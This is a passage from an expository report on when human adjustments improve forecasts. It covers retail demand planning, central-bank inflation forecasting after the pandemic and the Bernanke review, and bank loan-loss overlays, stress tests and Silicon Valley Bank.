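Fildes and Goodwin give an example in which the software forecasts 600 units, the planner raises this to 650, and the company sells 580. The software's error is 20 and the planner's is 70, so the forecast value added is 20 − 70 = −50 units. One such result proves little, because a sound adjustment can increase the error by chance, but over a few hundred forecasts luck should mostly average out.

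The software's value added can be calculated the same way, by subtracting its error from the naive forecast's error. On the retailer's forecasts that nobody changed, the naive error averaged 17.5% and the software's 19.3%, so the software's value added was −1.8 percentage points.

The calculation is easy, but it requires the company to save every version of a forecast, and many systems make the comparison difficult. At the four companies, planners could not reliably see on their screens whether past changes had helped, so they had little chance to learn from those changes.

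Forecast value added compares two forecasts after the event. A tracking signal warns that one forecast has started to miss in the same direction every time. It divides the running sum of the errors by the usual size of an error:

$$T = \frac{\sum (y_t - f_t)}{\text{usual absolute error}}$$

Errors in opposite directions mostly cancel out in the sum, so it grows large mainly when forecasts keep missing in the same direction. Suppose forecasts for a product usually miss by 10 units, and the company investigates when the signal, which is the sum divided by that usual miss, reaches 4 or −4. A rival then opens nearby, and every weekly forecast is now 20 units too high. The signal is −20/10 = −2 after one week and −40/10 = −4 after two, so the company investigates only after it has over-forecast by a total of 40 units.

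In practice the alarm can take longer, because many companies keep updating the usual error and the new misses raise it. If each new error gets a weight of 10%, the usual error grows to 11.9 by the second week, the signal reaches only −3.4, and the alarm sounds in week three. Even with a fixed usual error, a smaller loss of 5 units a week would take eight weeks to trigger the alarm. A lower limit would give faster warnings but more false alarms.

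Companies could also run the signal on the planners' own forecasts. A planner who raises the forecast for the same product too far month after month would trigger it quickly. Petropoulos and colleagues found this kind of persistence.

### Overriding automated stock decisions

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, tested how overriding a software tool affected profit at a chain that sells car parts. The tool marked products for removal from particular stores, and merchants, the staff who manage the product range, could decide to keep them. For each of 4,397 products, the chain followed the tool's recommendations in a random 15% of stores and the merchants' decisions in the rest.

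The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. They lost money on mature and declining products, which have long sales records, but made money on products whose sales were still growing. This fits the idea that people help most where the record is short. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) therefore suggests letting buyers choose which products to stock and the algorithm decide how much goes to each store.

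Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, found the opposite overall result at a spare-parts chain. Twenty-four merchants could change the demand forecast, but an algorithm still calculated the stock from it. This raised profit by 4.92% compared with full automation. The merchants' changes added 2,361 to the variance of the forecast errors but removed about 4,130 by offsetting the software's mistakes, so they easily met the condition for a useful adjustment.

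The tenth of products that had earned the most the year before accounted for about two-thirds of the total gain, and merchants reduced profit on many of the low earners. Merchants cut the squared forecast error by more than half for growing products but barely changed it for established ones. The two experiments are consistent with the idea that people should change a model's inputs and leave its decisions alone, but they don't prove it because they involved different tasks.

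*Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* examines why supermarket staff sometimes make the opposite mistake and order less than the system proposes just after a product has sold out, when one would expect them to order more. If the shelf is empty by noon, the till records no sales of the product that afternoon, so the day's total understates demand. Staff who take that total for demand order too little and cause another shortage. Managers could prevent some of these shortages at reasonable cost by blocking such cuts. Downward changes are therefore not always safe, especially when staff have no outside news and have misread a sales figure.

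### Evidence from the pandemic

The forecasts from the four companies and the drug multinational date from 2003 to 2006, when nothing like a pandemic hit demand. In 2020, panic buying and meals at home changed grocery sales faster than automated ordering systems could adjust. *AI powered forecasting under disruption*, which draws lessons from that period, recommends that AI supply the base forecast and planners keep the final decision. It also reports that companies coped better with operational limits when their forecasting, supply and production teams worked closely together. This supports giving planners a say, but a count of how many pandemic adjustments improved on the base forecast would be stronger evidence.

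*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* describes a 1992 study in which experienced warehouse planners did about as well as a statistical method when sales were steady, and better when sales varied a lot. But at the four companies, adjustments helped less for products with volatile sales. Both results can be true, because sales may vary for reasons that planners know about or for no reason anyone can see.

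When the pandemic began in March 2020, any planner knew that restaurants were closing and people would cook more at home, so demand for a product like flour would clearly rise. Planners had to guess by how much, since nobody had sales figures from an earlier lockdown, but even a rough increase to the forecast would probably have helped.

### Testing the remedies

Banning small adjustments, the simplest remedy, mostly made forecasts less accurate when Fildes and colleagues tested it on later data they had held back. They deleted the smaller half of the adjustments. The average error on lowered forecasts rose from 29.8% to 36.0% at the manufacturers and from 23.6% to 27.0% at the retailer, because most of the small cuts had been in the right direction. The average error on raised forecasts hardly improved at the retailer and got worse at the manufacturers, because a few huge increases had caused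 most of the error. A minimum size for increases alone may still be worth having, because it would save time in meetings.

Averaging the planner's forecast with the software's halves every adjustment, so it helps when planners adjust too much. It reduced the median error from 21.7% to 18.1% on the manufacturers' forecasts that planners had raised, but increased the average error from 23.6% to 27.8% on the retailer's forecasts that planners had lowered, often by too little.

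Petropoulos and colleagues averaged the managers' forecasts with the software's only after big losses. The forecasts for those months went from 14% worse than the software's to 3.5% better, and the managers' overall record went from 2.1% worse to 1.9% better. Ignoring the managers completely after a big loss helped less, so even these adjustments contained some useful information. The researchers tested the rule on the same data in which they had found the pattern, so other companies would probably gain less.

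Averaging also halves the adjustments a company most needs. If a planner correctly expects a strike to cut sales by 30 units, averaging leaves the forecast 15 units too high.

A more flexible method is to fit a second model to the planner's past changes and use it to correct new ones. This reduced the average error on raised forecasts from 42.5% to 32.9% at the manufacturers and from 47.7% to 27.4% at the retailer, without seriously worsening lowered ones. Correcting planners' bias also made forecasts more accurate in the analysis of six studies. But planners who know that a computer will shrink their increases may start to exaggerate them or put in less effort. *Investigating the added value of integrating human judgement* compares restricting planners' adjustments with using their judgement as an input to the model. Using it as an input improved accuracy in every scenario and was more profitable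 than restriction.

Written reasons for adjustments are harder to assess because companies rarely collect them properly. In a survey of 149 forecasters, 69% said their companies recorded these reasons, but none of the four companies that Fildes and Goodwin observed did so effectively. Three had software with a space for notes, but planners used it so haphazardly that they couldn't explain their past adjustments from the notes.

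Having planners choose a reason for each adjustment from a fixed list would discourage groundless changes. It would also let the company calculate forecast value added separately for promotions, price changes and strikes. If planners were good at adjusting for strikes but bad at adjusting for promotions, the company could average their promotion forecasts with the software's and keep their strike adjustments unchanged. This requires enough past cases of each kind. A first lockdown or a new tariff has none, so a manager would have to judge the planner's reason on its merits.

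## Central-bank forecasts after the pandemic, the invasion of Ukraine and the Iran war

Interest rates affect prices slowly, so a central bank must set them according to where it thinks inflation is heading. It may have to wait a year or more to learn whether adjusting a forecast helped, while a demand planner learns within weeks. A central bank also makes far fewer forecasts than a retailer, so it takes much longer to tell skill from luck.

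The Bank of England invited Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasts after inflation far exceeded them. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) describes a process that starts about six weeks before a policy meeting. Staff update the previous quarter's forecast with new data. The nine members of the Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, then discuss it with the staff and add their own adjustments, which the Bank calls judgements. Bernanke writes that no central bank relies entirely on models.

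### What to do with the data from 2020

In April 2020, the US unemployment rate rose by 10 percentage points, about a hundred times its typical monthly change. Anyone fitting a model to data that include that month has to decide how to treat it.

The question matters most for the vector autoregression (VAR), a common forecasting model in which each variable depends on the recent values of all the variables. Fitting a VAR minimizes squared errors, so one error 50 times the usual size counts as much as 2,500 ordinary ones. In *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, Lenza and Primiceri (2020) fitted a VAR to monthly US data on jobs, consumption and prices from December 1988 to May 2020. When they treated the last three months like any others, the estimated effects of a rise in unemployment grew without limit instead of fading.

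Their remedy keeps those months but lets the shocks be larger:

$$y_t = c + B_1 y_{t-1} + \dots + B_p y_{t-p} + s_t\,\varepsilon_t$$

Here y is the list of variables, the B terms are the weights to be estimated, ε is an ordinary shock and s is its scale. The scale is 1 until February 2020 and is estimated for the next three months, at about 17 for March, 70 for April and 20 for May. Dividing the whole equation by s gives an ordinary fit in which each month has a weight of 1/s², so April 2020 has about 1/4,900 of the weight of a normal month.

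Dropping the month altogether amounts to setting s to infinity, so it is no surprise that both methods gave very similar weights B. They differ in the uncertainty they attach to forecasts. Lenza and Primiceri assumed that the extra scale would shrink by about 20% a month after May:

$$s = 1 + 19 \times 0.8^{k}$$

where k is the number of months since May 2020. On this formula, shocks in December 2020 are still about five times their normal size, and in May 2021 a little over twice. A model fitted only to data up to February 2020 treats all those months as normal. Its ranges for consumer spending were implausibly narrow. The 2020 paper warned that dropping the data "vastly underestimates uncertainty", but in the published version, Lenza and Primiceri (2022), in *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020*, say only that it "may" do so.

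Schorfheide and Song (2021), in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, tested the simpler method in real time. They fitted a VAR of eleven US series, which they had built years earlier, to data up to January 2020 and published its unadjusted forecasts every month from April 2020 to August 2021. Each forecast started from the new data, but those data did not affect the model's weights.

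The first forecasts were poor. At the end of April the model predicted that GDP would fall by 2.8% in the second quarter, but it fell by 9.4%. The median forecast in the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters was much closer. Those forecasters had a week or two longer and could take account of lockdowns that were not yet in the data. A month later the model had the April figures and was too pessimistic. It predicted that GDP would stay 15% to 20% below its pre-pandemic level until the end of 2021, because past shocks to the American economy had faded slowly. GDP recovered fully over that period. Fitting the model to the spring data as well would have made this forecast worse, with GDP more than 40% down by the end of 2020.

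From July 2020, the unadjusted model did about as well as the professionals, and somewhat better for GDP. Neither foresaw the inflation of 2021. In late 2020, both forecast that it would be around 2%. Schorfheide and Song recommend leaving out only the data from March to June 2020. When they adapted Lenza and Primiceri's method to their own model, the central forecasts hardly changed, but the forecast ranges became much wider, and unreasonably wide for GDP, because the extra variance faded too slowly.

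That is limited evidence against the wider ranges, because it comes from a single recovery and an outcome near the middle of a wide range does not prove the range was too wide. A compromise between excluding the pandemic data and using it in full seems possible. *Pandemic Priors* treats complete exclusion as one extreme of a more general method, and finds that the best setting discounts most, but not all, of the pandemic signal.

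In each case, people supplied the date when the data became abnormal and the reason. Lenza and Primiceri point out that standard models of changing variance are estimated from past changes, so if the size of shocks has never more than tripled from one month to the next, such models would handle a seventyfold increase poorly. But people can know the date without knowing whether the economy works differently afterwards. If it does, the newest data are the most valuable, and dropping them is a mistake.

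### Adding the latest error to the next forecast

Once a model is in use, forecasters can respond to a structural break by adding the model's latest error to the next forecast. This method, called intercept correction, is a version of the habit that Lucas described.

Suppose the outcome is the model's forecast plus a shift d plus random noise with a variance of 1. Without a correction, the expected squared error is d² + 1. The latest error equals d plus last period's noise, so adding it removes the shift but brings in the old noise:

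$$\text{new error} = (d + e_{t+1}) - (d + e_t) = e_{t+1} - e_t$$

With the correction, the expected squared error is 2, whatever the size of the shift. That is down from 10 for a shift of 3, but up from 1 if there was no shift. The correction reduces the expected squared error when the shift is larger than 1, the standard deviation of the noise.

All this assumes that the shift lasts. If it affected only one period, the correction wrongly adds 3 to a later forecast. The table also includes a cautious forecaster who adds half of the latest error.

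| Situation | No correction | Half the error added | Whole error added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of 3 that lasts | 10 | 3.5 | 2 |
| No shift | 1 | 1.25 | 2 |
| Shift of 3 that is already over | 1 | 3.5 | 11 |

After a shift of 3, a full correction is better than none only if the probability that the shift will last is above 56%. Half a correction is the best of the three choices when that probability is between about 28% and 83%. When the cause is new, past errors are no guide to the probability, so someone has to judge it from what they know about the cause. Central banks had to make this kind of judgement in 2021 about whether high inflation would pass by itself.

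Forecasters can also use models' errors from an earlier crisis to correct forecasts in a new one. Schorfheide and Song mention work by Foroni, Marcellino and Stevanovic, who did this for the pandemic with errors from the Great Recession. Forecasters can make this correction before they see how wrong the models are in the new crisis, but it works only if the two crises are alike.

### Do economists' adjustments help?

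Few forecasters keep both the model's forecast and their own adjusted version. In 1990 McNees, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, obtained both from four prominent American forecasters. The unadjusted forecasts already included a fixed rule for correcting for recent errors, so the comparison measured what people added beyond that rule.

Forecasters' adjustments improved 62% of 841 forecasts for one quarter ahead. They improved 90% of the forecasts of short-term interest rates but only 36% of those of imports, probably because forecasters could look up the current interest rate, while the models used quarterly data, and reliable import figures arrive late. Much of the forecasters' context was therefore just fresher data, which a model with monthly or daily inputs could now use too.

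For forecasts one and two years ahead, the share of improvements fell to 57% and 58%. McNees treated these results as tentative because the longer forecasts overlap and all come from a period of about three years. Two of the four forecasters did worse at long range than at short range.

McNees scored each adjustment with the same ratio that Petropoulos and colleagues later applied to drug sales. Of the one-quarter adjustments, 26% went in the wrong direction and another 11% overshot so far that they made the forecast worse. Another 17% overshot but still helped, and 46% helped but were too small. McNees also calculated how much weight each forecaster should have given to the adjustments for each variable. Of these weights, 32 were clearly below 1 and only 13 were clearly above. Like the planners who adjusted sales forecasts, most forecasters would have gained by making smaller adjustments.

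Still, a 62% success rate is better than the drug company's 49%. Economists who publish a few dozen figures a quarter can think about each one, and their mistakes are public.

Galvão, Garratt and Mitchell (2021), in *Does judgment improve macroeconomic density forecasts?*, studied forecasts of British growth and inflation that give a probability for each possible outcome. They defined judgement as the difference between professional forecasters' probabilities and those from statistical models. The models were hard to beat overall, but changing the centre of the forecast tended to help at short horizons and in times of unusual uncertainty, which is when people are most likely to know something the data don't yet show. Changing the width made short-range forecasts worse, although it could improve estimates of extreme outcomes further ahead. Making the forecast lopsided, to show more risk on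 one side, usually reduced accuracy.

These results suggest that people are better at noticing that conditions have changed than at saying how uncertain they are. The measure is rough, though, because it counts every difference between a professional's forecast and the model's as judgement, including differences that arise because the professional used a different model.

### The inflation misses of 2021 and 2022

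The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, in forecasts of inflation one year ahead. Each figure is a root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared error. The last column gives the error in the average forecast for Britain from economists outside the Bank.

| Period | Bank of England | European Central Bank | Outside forecasters, UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
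| Early 2020 to early 2021 | 1.02 | 0.96 | 1.25 |
| Spring 2021 to autumn 2023 | 4.60 | 4.99 | 4.67 |

Errors at both central banks grew about sevenfold. The Bank's errors had a correlation of 0.97 with those of outside forecasters, so its regional agents, who gather news from local businesses, gave it no visible advantage a year ahead. Its typical error for the next quarter was 1.23 points, which was large by its own standards but far smaller than the 4.60 points for forecasts a year ahead.

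Bernanke blames the Bank of England's unusually large forecast errors on the pandemic, broken supply chains and sharp rises in energy and other commodity prices, especially after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Oil prices rose by about 150% between the start of 2021 and June 2022, and British gas prices had risen by 520% by August 2022. He concludes that such errors were probably inevitable, and that the Bank did no worse overall than its peers.

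Bank of England staff base the forecast's assumptions about oil and gas prices mainly on futures contracts, in which traders agree today on a price for later delivery. If traders do not foresee a war, the forecast will be wrong even if the rest of the model is perfect. But these assumptions were only part of the problem, because inflation began its sustained rise in 2021, months before the invasion of Ukraine. Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting* argues that the Bank seriously underestimated how much the energy crisis would raise inflation and at first thought the rise was temporary. It suggests that the Bank relied too much on people continuing to expect low inflation.

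That idea was built into the Bank's main model, COMPASS, which fixes long-run inflation expectations at 2% and tends to bring inflation back to 2% too quickly. COMPASS has only 18 variables and no detailed energy sector. A better gas price would have fixed the input, but the model would still have tended to bring inflation down too quickly. The committee eventually adjusted for this by raising its forecasts of wages and inflation, after members noticed that wages were responding to inflation more strongly, and for longer, than the models predicted.

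The Bank shows its uncertainty in fan charts, which surround the forecast with bands that widen into the future. The widest band should contain the outcome nine times in ten. Staff base the width on the Bank's errors since 2004 but choose to give those of 2020 less weight. This makes a big difference for GDP, where the typical one-year error reached almost 13 points in the first pandemic year. It probably mattered little for inflation, because that year's errors were still only about 1 point. Committee members can widen a chart when they think the past is a poor guide, but Bernanke found that they seldom do.

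### Models, judgement and a rule about announced policy

The most serious faults Bernanke found were in the forecasting software and models. Some of the software was out of date, staff copied results from one model to another by hand, and producing each forecast left them too little time to maintain the models. Staff no longer used COMPASS even to estimate the effects of changing interest rates. They mainly used it to combine the results of other models with people's adjustments.

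Bernanke accepted that adjustments were necessary but worried about how they accumulated. Each quarter's forecast starts from the last one, and staff usually add new adjustments to the old ones. If they have to raise the wage forecast every quarter, the wage equation is probably wrong, and another adjustment hides the fault without fixing it. Adjusting gradually can also delay recognition of a structural break. Bernanke recommended that staff regularly trace large errors to their causes and meet the committee to decide whether a model needs to change. This is like using a tracking signal on a sales forecast, with the added requirement that people act on its warnings.

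Sometimes people had the right context but a rule kept them from using it. By convention, the Bank bases its forecasts on announced government policy. In February 2021 the government was paying the wages of workers whose jobs the pandemic had interrupted. Most people expected it to extend the scheme, but it had not yet said so, and the Bank's forecast left the extension out. The government announced it shortly afterwards, and unemployment turned out lower than the Bank had predicted. In November 2022 the Bank forecast a mild but long recession that never happened, and Bernanke again attributes part of the error to assumptions set from outside.

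The committee follows announced policy and the interest rates implied by markets so that it doesn't have to predict what politicians will do or commit itself on rates. But the published forecast may differ from what the committee's members believe. They could make an offsetting adjustment elsewhere, though Bernanke warns that this would mislead investors about the path of rates the committee thinks is needed.

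The Bank of England (2024) welcomed the review on the day it came out and called it careful and thorough.

### Scenarios for tariffs and wars

Bernanke's main remedy for these problems was to publish scenarios alongside the central forecast. A scenario shows what would happen under a different assumption, such as how inflation would change if energy prices were 20% higher. The Bank had already published scenarios for cheaper oil and a larger workforce in 2015, and for energy prices and persistent inflation in late 2021 and 2022. Bernanke wanted scenarios to become a regular part of each forecast round and wanted the fan charts dropped.

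Scenarios also help the committee choose policy. If it most fears high inflation, it can compare two paths for interest rates under that scenario and decide how much higher to keep rates as a precaution. The calculation should include the central bank's own response, because a scenario in which energy prices soar and interest rates never move exaggerates the damage.

In May 2025 the Bank of England published two scenarios alongside its forecast, one with weaker demand and one with more persistent inflation. The Bank of Canada had gone further in April, replacing its usual central forecast with two scenarios because American tariff policy was changing from week to week. In the milder scenario, tariffs stayed limited, growth weakened temporarily and inflation remained near 2%. In the harsher one, a long trade war pushed Canada into recession in 2025 and inflation above 3% in 2026. Canadian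 output shrank in the second quarter of 2025 but grew again in the third, so by the autumn the milder scenario looked closer to what had happened.

The Iran war began on 28 February 2026. Futures prices from before that day could reflect the war only as far as traders had expected it, so forecasts based on them needed a new path for energy prices. The Bank of England gives its staff and committee some freedom to change that path. But if they give only a single new path, readers can't distinguish the judgement about how long energy will stay expensive from the judgement about how wages will respond.

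An invented example shows why forecasters need to judge the course of the war separately from the response of households and firms. Suppose energy makes up 8% of household spending and its price rises by 50%. This adds 4 points to inflation in the first year. If energy stays at the higher price, it adds nothing in the second year, because inflation measures the change in prices and not their level. If it falls back to the old price, it takes almost 4 points off. But if workers win larger pay rises to make up for the first year and firms pass on the cost, inflation can stay high in the second year even after energy prices stop rising. Whether energy prices stay high or fall back depends on the course of the war, which diplomats may understand better than economists. Whether wages and other prices follow depends on households and firms, and the experience of 2022 is useful for judging how they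 will behave.

Critics object that a scenario without a probability can't be scored. If outcomes fall outside a fan chart's 90% band half the time, the band is too narrow, but a bank that publishes one scenario with high inflation and another with low inflation can point to whichever came closer. In *The Bernanke Review*, Aikman and Barwell's collection of responses from people who follow the Bank, Tomasz Wieladek of the investment firm T. Rowe Price argues that tying guidance on interest rates to scenarios may also raise the extra return investors demand for holding British assets.

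Scenarios can be scored despite this objection, because they are conditional forecasts that analysts can test once they know what happened. Bernanke suggests rerunning old forecasts with the actual values of the assumptions. Say a scenario for the Iran war predicted inflation of 3% and the outcome was 5%. If the same model gives 4.5% when staff enter the energy prices that actually occurred, then 1.5 percentage points of the miss came from the assumed prices and 0.5 from the model and people's adjustments. Rerunning a forecast can also show that a scenario looked accurate only because an error in the assumed energy price offset an error in the wage equation.

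This test works only if the bank publishes its assumptions as numbers, such as an oil price for each quarter rather than "a prolonged conflict", and keeps the model as it was. The test does not show whether the bank chose the right scenarios, because a bank could pass every time without ever having published the scenario that came true. Over several years, outsiders could count how often inflation fell outside the full range of published scenarios, which would at least show whether that range was too narrow.

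Attaching probabilities would make scoring easier, but they would come from the same people whose judgements about lopsided risks mostly made forecasts worse in the study by Galvão and colleagues. A bank could reasonably keep the probabilities private until it had scored enough of them to know whether they were any good.

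## Banks: corrections to loan-loss models, and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank

When a commercial bank raises its forecast of loan losses, its reported profit falls at once by the full amount, whereas a central bank's finances stay the same when it raises its inflation forecast. Commercial bank managers therefore have a stake in the forecasts they adjust, as Zillow's managers did in the offers they raised, so it matters who checks their changes.

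### From default rates to a provision

Banks in Europe and many other places follow IFRS 9, an accounting standard that took effect in 2018. It requires a bank to set money aside for the loan losses it expects, without waiting for borrowers to stop paying. Accountants call this money a provision, and its size is the expected credit loss (ECL):

$$\text{ECL} = \text{PD} \times \text{LGD} \times \text{EAD}$$

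PD is the probability that a borrower defaults, LGD is the share of the debt the bank loses after selling any collateral, and EAD is the amount owed at the time of default. A €100 million portfolio with a 2% default probability and a 40% loss on defaulted loans needs a provision of 0.02 × 0.40 × €100 million, or €0.8 million.

As Folpmers (2024) explains, banks typically predict loan losses with models based on historical data. If managers think the model omits a threat, they can add an adjustment called an overlay. For example, if an overlay raises the default probability to 3% and the provision from €0.8 million to €1.2 million, the extra €0.4 million comes out of this year's profit. When the bank later decides the threat has passed, it releases the overlay and the €0.4 million goes back into profit.

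The provision also depends on how far ahead the bank must look. For a healthy loan (Stage 1 in the standard), the bank counts only defaults in the next twelve months. If the credit risk has risen significantly since the bank made the loan, the loan moves to Stage 2 and the bank must count defaults over the loan's remaining life.

### What earlier recessions left out

In most recessions, output falls and defaults rise. A model fitted to those recessions would have forecast mass defaults when GDP collapsed in spring 2020. But governments paid wages, guaranteed loans and gave borrowers more time to repay, and defaults stayed low. This support was widely reported, so a bank had good reason to forecast fewer defaults than its model did, at least until the support ended.

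A loan-loss model refitted with pandemic data from 2020 may treat a deep recession as nearly harmless to borrowers, which is true only if governments support borrowers again. The analyst could drop or discount the pandemic months, as economic forecasters did. The analyst could also add a variable for government support, but one pandemic is too little data to estimate its effect.

A new energy or tariff shock can cause the opposite error, because it may ruin some borrowers while barely changing the national figures that the model uses. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, makes this point in *IFRS 9 overlays and model improvements for novel risks* (2024). For example, GDP might hold up during a trade war while firms that depend on exports become insolvent.

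Suppose exporters account for €20 million of the €100 million portfolio, and a tariff raises their default probability from 2% to 7%. The portfolio's average default probability is now 3%, so the provision should be €1.2 million, as in the earlier example. If GDP has not changed, a model driven by GDP still gives €0.8 million.

The exporters' loans should probably move to Stage 2 as well. If they have four years left and a 7% chance of default in each year, the chance of default over that period is 1 − 0.93⁴, or about 25%. Before repayments and discounting, the required loss allowance is now about €2.0 million for the exporters alone and about €2.7 million for the whole portfolio. A manager who spots the tariff but only adds €0.4 million to the total covers less than half of the expected loss.

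### How banks used overlays

Overlays became common during the pandemic, and the ECB found that they did not shrink as new data came in, contrary to many people's expectations. From the end of 2020 to the end of 2023, they made up roughly a quarter of provisions on performing loans (loans whose borrowers are still paying). The share varied widely between banks, partly because some relied on purely subjective estimates. Zanders, a consultancy, found that most of the banks it examined cut their overlays in 2024, which lowered their provisions relative to their loans.

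The ECB's figures come from a survey of 51 banks in November 2022, which it repeated a year later. The ECB asked the banks how they provided for what it called novel risks, such as disrupted energy supplies, broken supply chains, inflation, climate damage and geopolitical conflict. In the second round it added high interest rates. These risks all lack the historical data that loan-loss models need.

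The ECB considers an overlay based on a sound method the best answer to that lack of data. It considers forcing the risk into a statistical model without enough data worse, because this spoils a model that works for ordinary risks, and ignoring the risk worst of all. Depending on the risk, between 53% and 76% of banks used overlays in the second round. The share of banks that provided in some way for climate and environmental risks rose from 16% to 55% in a year, after the ECB had sent banks individual recommendations.

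According to the ECB, good practice starts with the borrowers. Some banks recalculated individual firms' accounts assuming higher interest costs, then worked out how the firms' credit ratings would change. Others simulated how a further fall in property values would affect the amount they could recover. A few identified which clients depended on foreign demand, which a bank needs to know in a tariff dispute.

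Poor practice was also widespread. Between 12% and 21% of banks, depending on the risk, relied on older models that allow for a novel risk only through its effect on the whole economy. Some used a single umbrella overlay for many risks, which made it unclear which risk it covered and when to release it. A third of banks lacked a sound process and relied too heavily on subjective judgement. Only 49% let their overlays affect, even in part, which loans moved to Stage 2, and the rest made the same mistake as the manager who adds €0.4 million to the total.

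The ECB found that banks with these weak practices on Stage 2 also held lower provisions relative to their loans. It argues that gathering more information about possible losses tends to increase provisions, so banks have a reason not to gather it. The comparison does not prove that poor methods caused the low provisions, because banks with safer borrowers need lower provisions and may also take less trouble over their methods.

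### Did overlays predict losses or smooth profits?

Overlays move profit between years, so managers can use them to make profits look steady. Suppose a bank earns €3.0 million before provisions in one year and €2.2 million in the next. If it adds the €0.4 million overlay in the good year and releases it in the bad one, it reports €2.6 million in both years, ignoring other provisions. An overlay added in good faith for an energy crisis that faded after a year would produce the same accounts.

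The ECB looked for signs of earnings smoothing in figures for the end of 2023. Banks with higher profits before provisions had larger overlays, and the relation was statistically significant. Provisions that came straight from the models showed no such relation. The ECB concluded that banks were using overlays to manage earnings as well as to forecast losses.

Smoothing probably explains at least some of this pattern, because an ECB study from November 2020, when interest rates were very low, had already found that provisions rose with profits. High rates in 2023 could also explain part of it. They raised banks' profits and strained their borrowers, so a bank with a lot of exposure to interest rates might have had both higher profits and a real need for an overlay. Many loan-loss models did not use interest rates as an input, so their provisions would have missed the strain.

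The ECB compared overlays with profits, not with the losses that followed, so its comparison doesn't show whether overlays predicted losses. A bank could test this by calculating forecast value added, with the model's provision as the base forecast and actual loan losses as the outcome. If an energy shock has a one in ten chance each year of causing €4 million of losses, the right overlay is €0.4 million. In nine years out of ten that overlay looks unnecessary, and in the tenth it covers a tenth of the loss. Distinguishing a well-judged overlay from a lucky one would therefore require results from many banks over many years.

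Regulators have meanwhile concentrated on methods. *European regulators turn up the heat on IFRS 9 model overlays* reports that the European Banking Authority and the Bank of England raised explicit concerns about overlays within a few weeks in late 2023. According to d-fine's *Novel Challenges from "Novel Risks"*, provisioning for novel risks is among the ECB's supervisory priorities for 2026 to 2028.

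### Starting from the loss

An overlay helps only with a threat that someone has already thought of. In a reverse stress test, staff start from a loss and work out what could cause it, which pushes them to think of other threats.

If the €100 million portfolio were a whole bank, with a 40% loss on each default, a €3 million loss would require €7.5 million of loans to go bad, beyond those the bank has already provided for. That is 7.5% of the portfolio, or 37.5% of the exporters' loans if only the exporters were in trouble. People then have to work out what could ruin more than a third of the exporters, because the formula can't identify the cause. Perhaps the exporters all sell to one country or ship through one strait.

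The ECB ran a reverse stress test with 110 banks in 2026 and announced the results on 31 July (ECB, 2026). *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (ECB, 2026) gives the full account. Each bank had to write a geopolitical scenario that would cut its CET1 ratio by at least 3 percentage points. This ratio is a bank's best-quality capital, mostly shareholders' money, divided by its risk-weighted assets. About a fifth of the banks chose a larger loss.

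The ECB still based the size of the loss on past data. Over the past two decades, in years when a European Union country's banks lost capital, the median fall was around 225 to 250 basis points, and the ECB chose a somewhat larger fall. A war worse than any shock in that period could cause an even larger loss.

Banks also had to assume that governments would offer no help beyond what they had already approved, which rules out new support of the kind that kept defaults low in the pandemic. A similar rule led to errors in the Bank of England's forecasts, but the assumption makes sense in a stress test, which should show whether a bank could cope without a rescue.

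The scenarios varied widely. Common triggers were military conflict, interrupted supplies of goods or energy, sanctions, political instability and cyberattacks. Many banks wrote about an escalation in Ukraine, trade disruption between China and the United States, or tension in the Taiwan Strait. About a quarter named a conflict in the Middle East, including the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. The Iran war had begun five months before the ECB published its results, so some of those banks may have been describing a conflict that had already started.

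Every scenario had to reach the target, so banks could not pass or fail in the usual sense. The scenarios differed in how extreme they had to be. The ECB points out that if a bank needs an implausibly deep recession to lose 3 points, either its assets are safe or its model responds too weakly to bad news. The exercise can therefore reveal a flaw in a model even though nobody knows what will happen.

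Most banks turned their scenarios into losses in a sensible way, mainly through bad loans or lower interest income. The ECB also found some odd results, such as loan losses that fell during a crisis, and scenarios with no clear link to a bank's most vulnerable loans. Some banks expected to keep growing as the economy shrank.

Banks also listed how they would respond. For example, 59% would suspend or cut dividends, 40% would sell loans or other assets, 22% would raise new capital and only 4% would use overlays. Each plan looked reasonable for one bank, but in a real crisis many banks would be selling similar assets at once. The ECB also thought some of the prices they hoped for were too optimistic.

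Its most serious criticism concerned cash. A bank's liquidity coverage ratio compares its easily sold assets with the cash it would need during 30 days of stress, and the minimum is 100%. In the banks' scenarios, the median ratio fell only from 186% to 163%. Several banks projected no meaningful strain on their cash, although they had assumed a heavy loss of capital. In effect, they assumed that depositors and other lenders would do very little when they heard about the loss. In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank's customers heard about a loss of $1.8 billion on a Wednesday and had withdrawn more than $40 billion by the end of the next day.

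### Silicon Valley Bank's alarm

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and the venture capital firms that invest in them. The Federal Reserve (Fed), which supervised SVB, called the bank's failure "a textbook case of mismanagement" in the cover letter to its April 2023 review (Federal Reserve, 2023).

The Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank* describes how the bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, when interest rates were very low and investors invested heavily in start-ups. The start-ups deposited the money at SVB, which put much of it into long-term bonds backed by mortgages. These bonds were very unlikely to default but would lose value if interest rates rose. About 94% of the deposits were above the government insurance limit, so most of the customers' money was at risk if the bank failed.

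SVB had a model that measured this danger. It calculated the economic value of equity (EVE), which is the present value of what a bank owns minus the present value of what it owes. When interest rates rise, long-term bonds lose value. Deposits also become less of a burden, provided customers leave their money in accounts that pay little, because the bank can keep borrowing below the market rate. With A for assets, L for deposits, and r for the interest rate,

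$$\Delta\text{EVE} \approx -(D_A A - D_L L)\,\Delta r$$

where D is duration, roughly the percentage by which a value falls when interest rates rise by one point. A bank can estimate the duration of its bonds from their terms. For deposits it has to guess how long customers will stay, since they can leave on any day.

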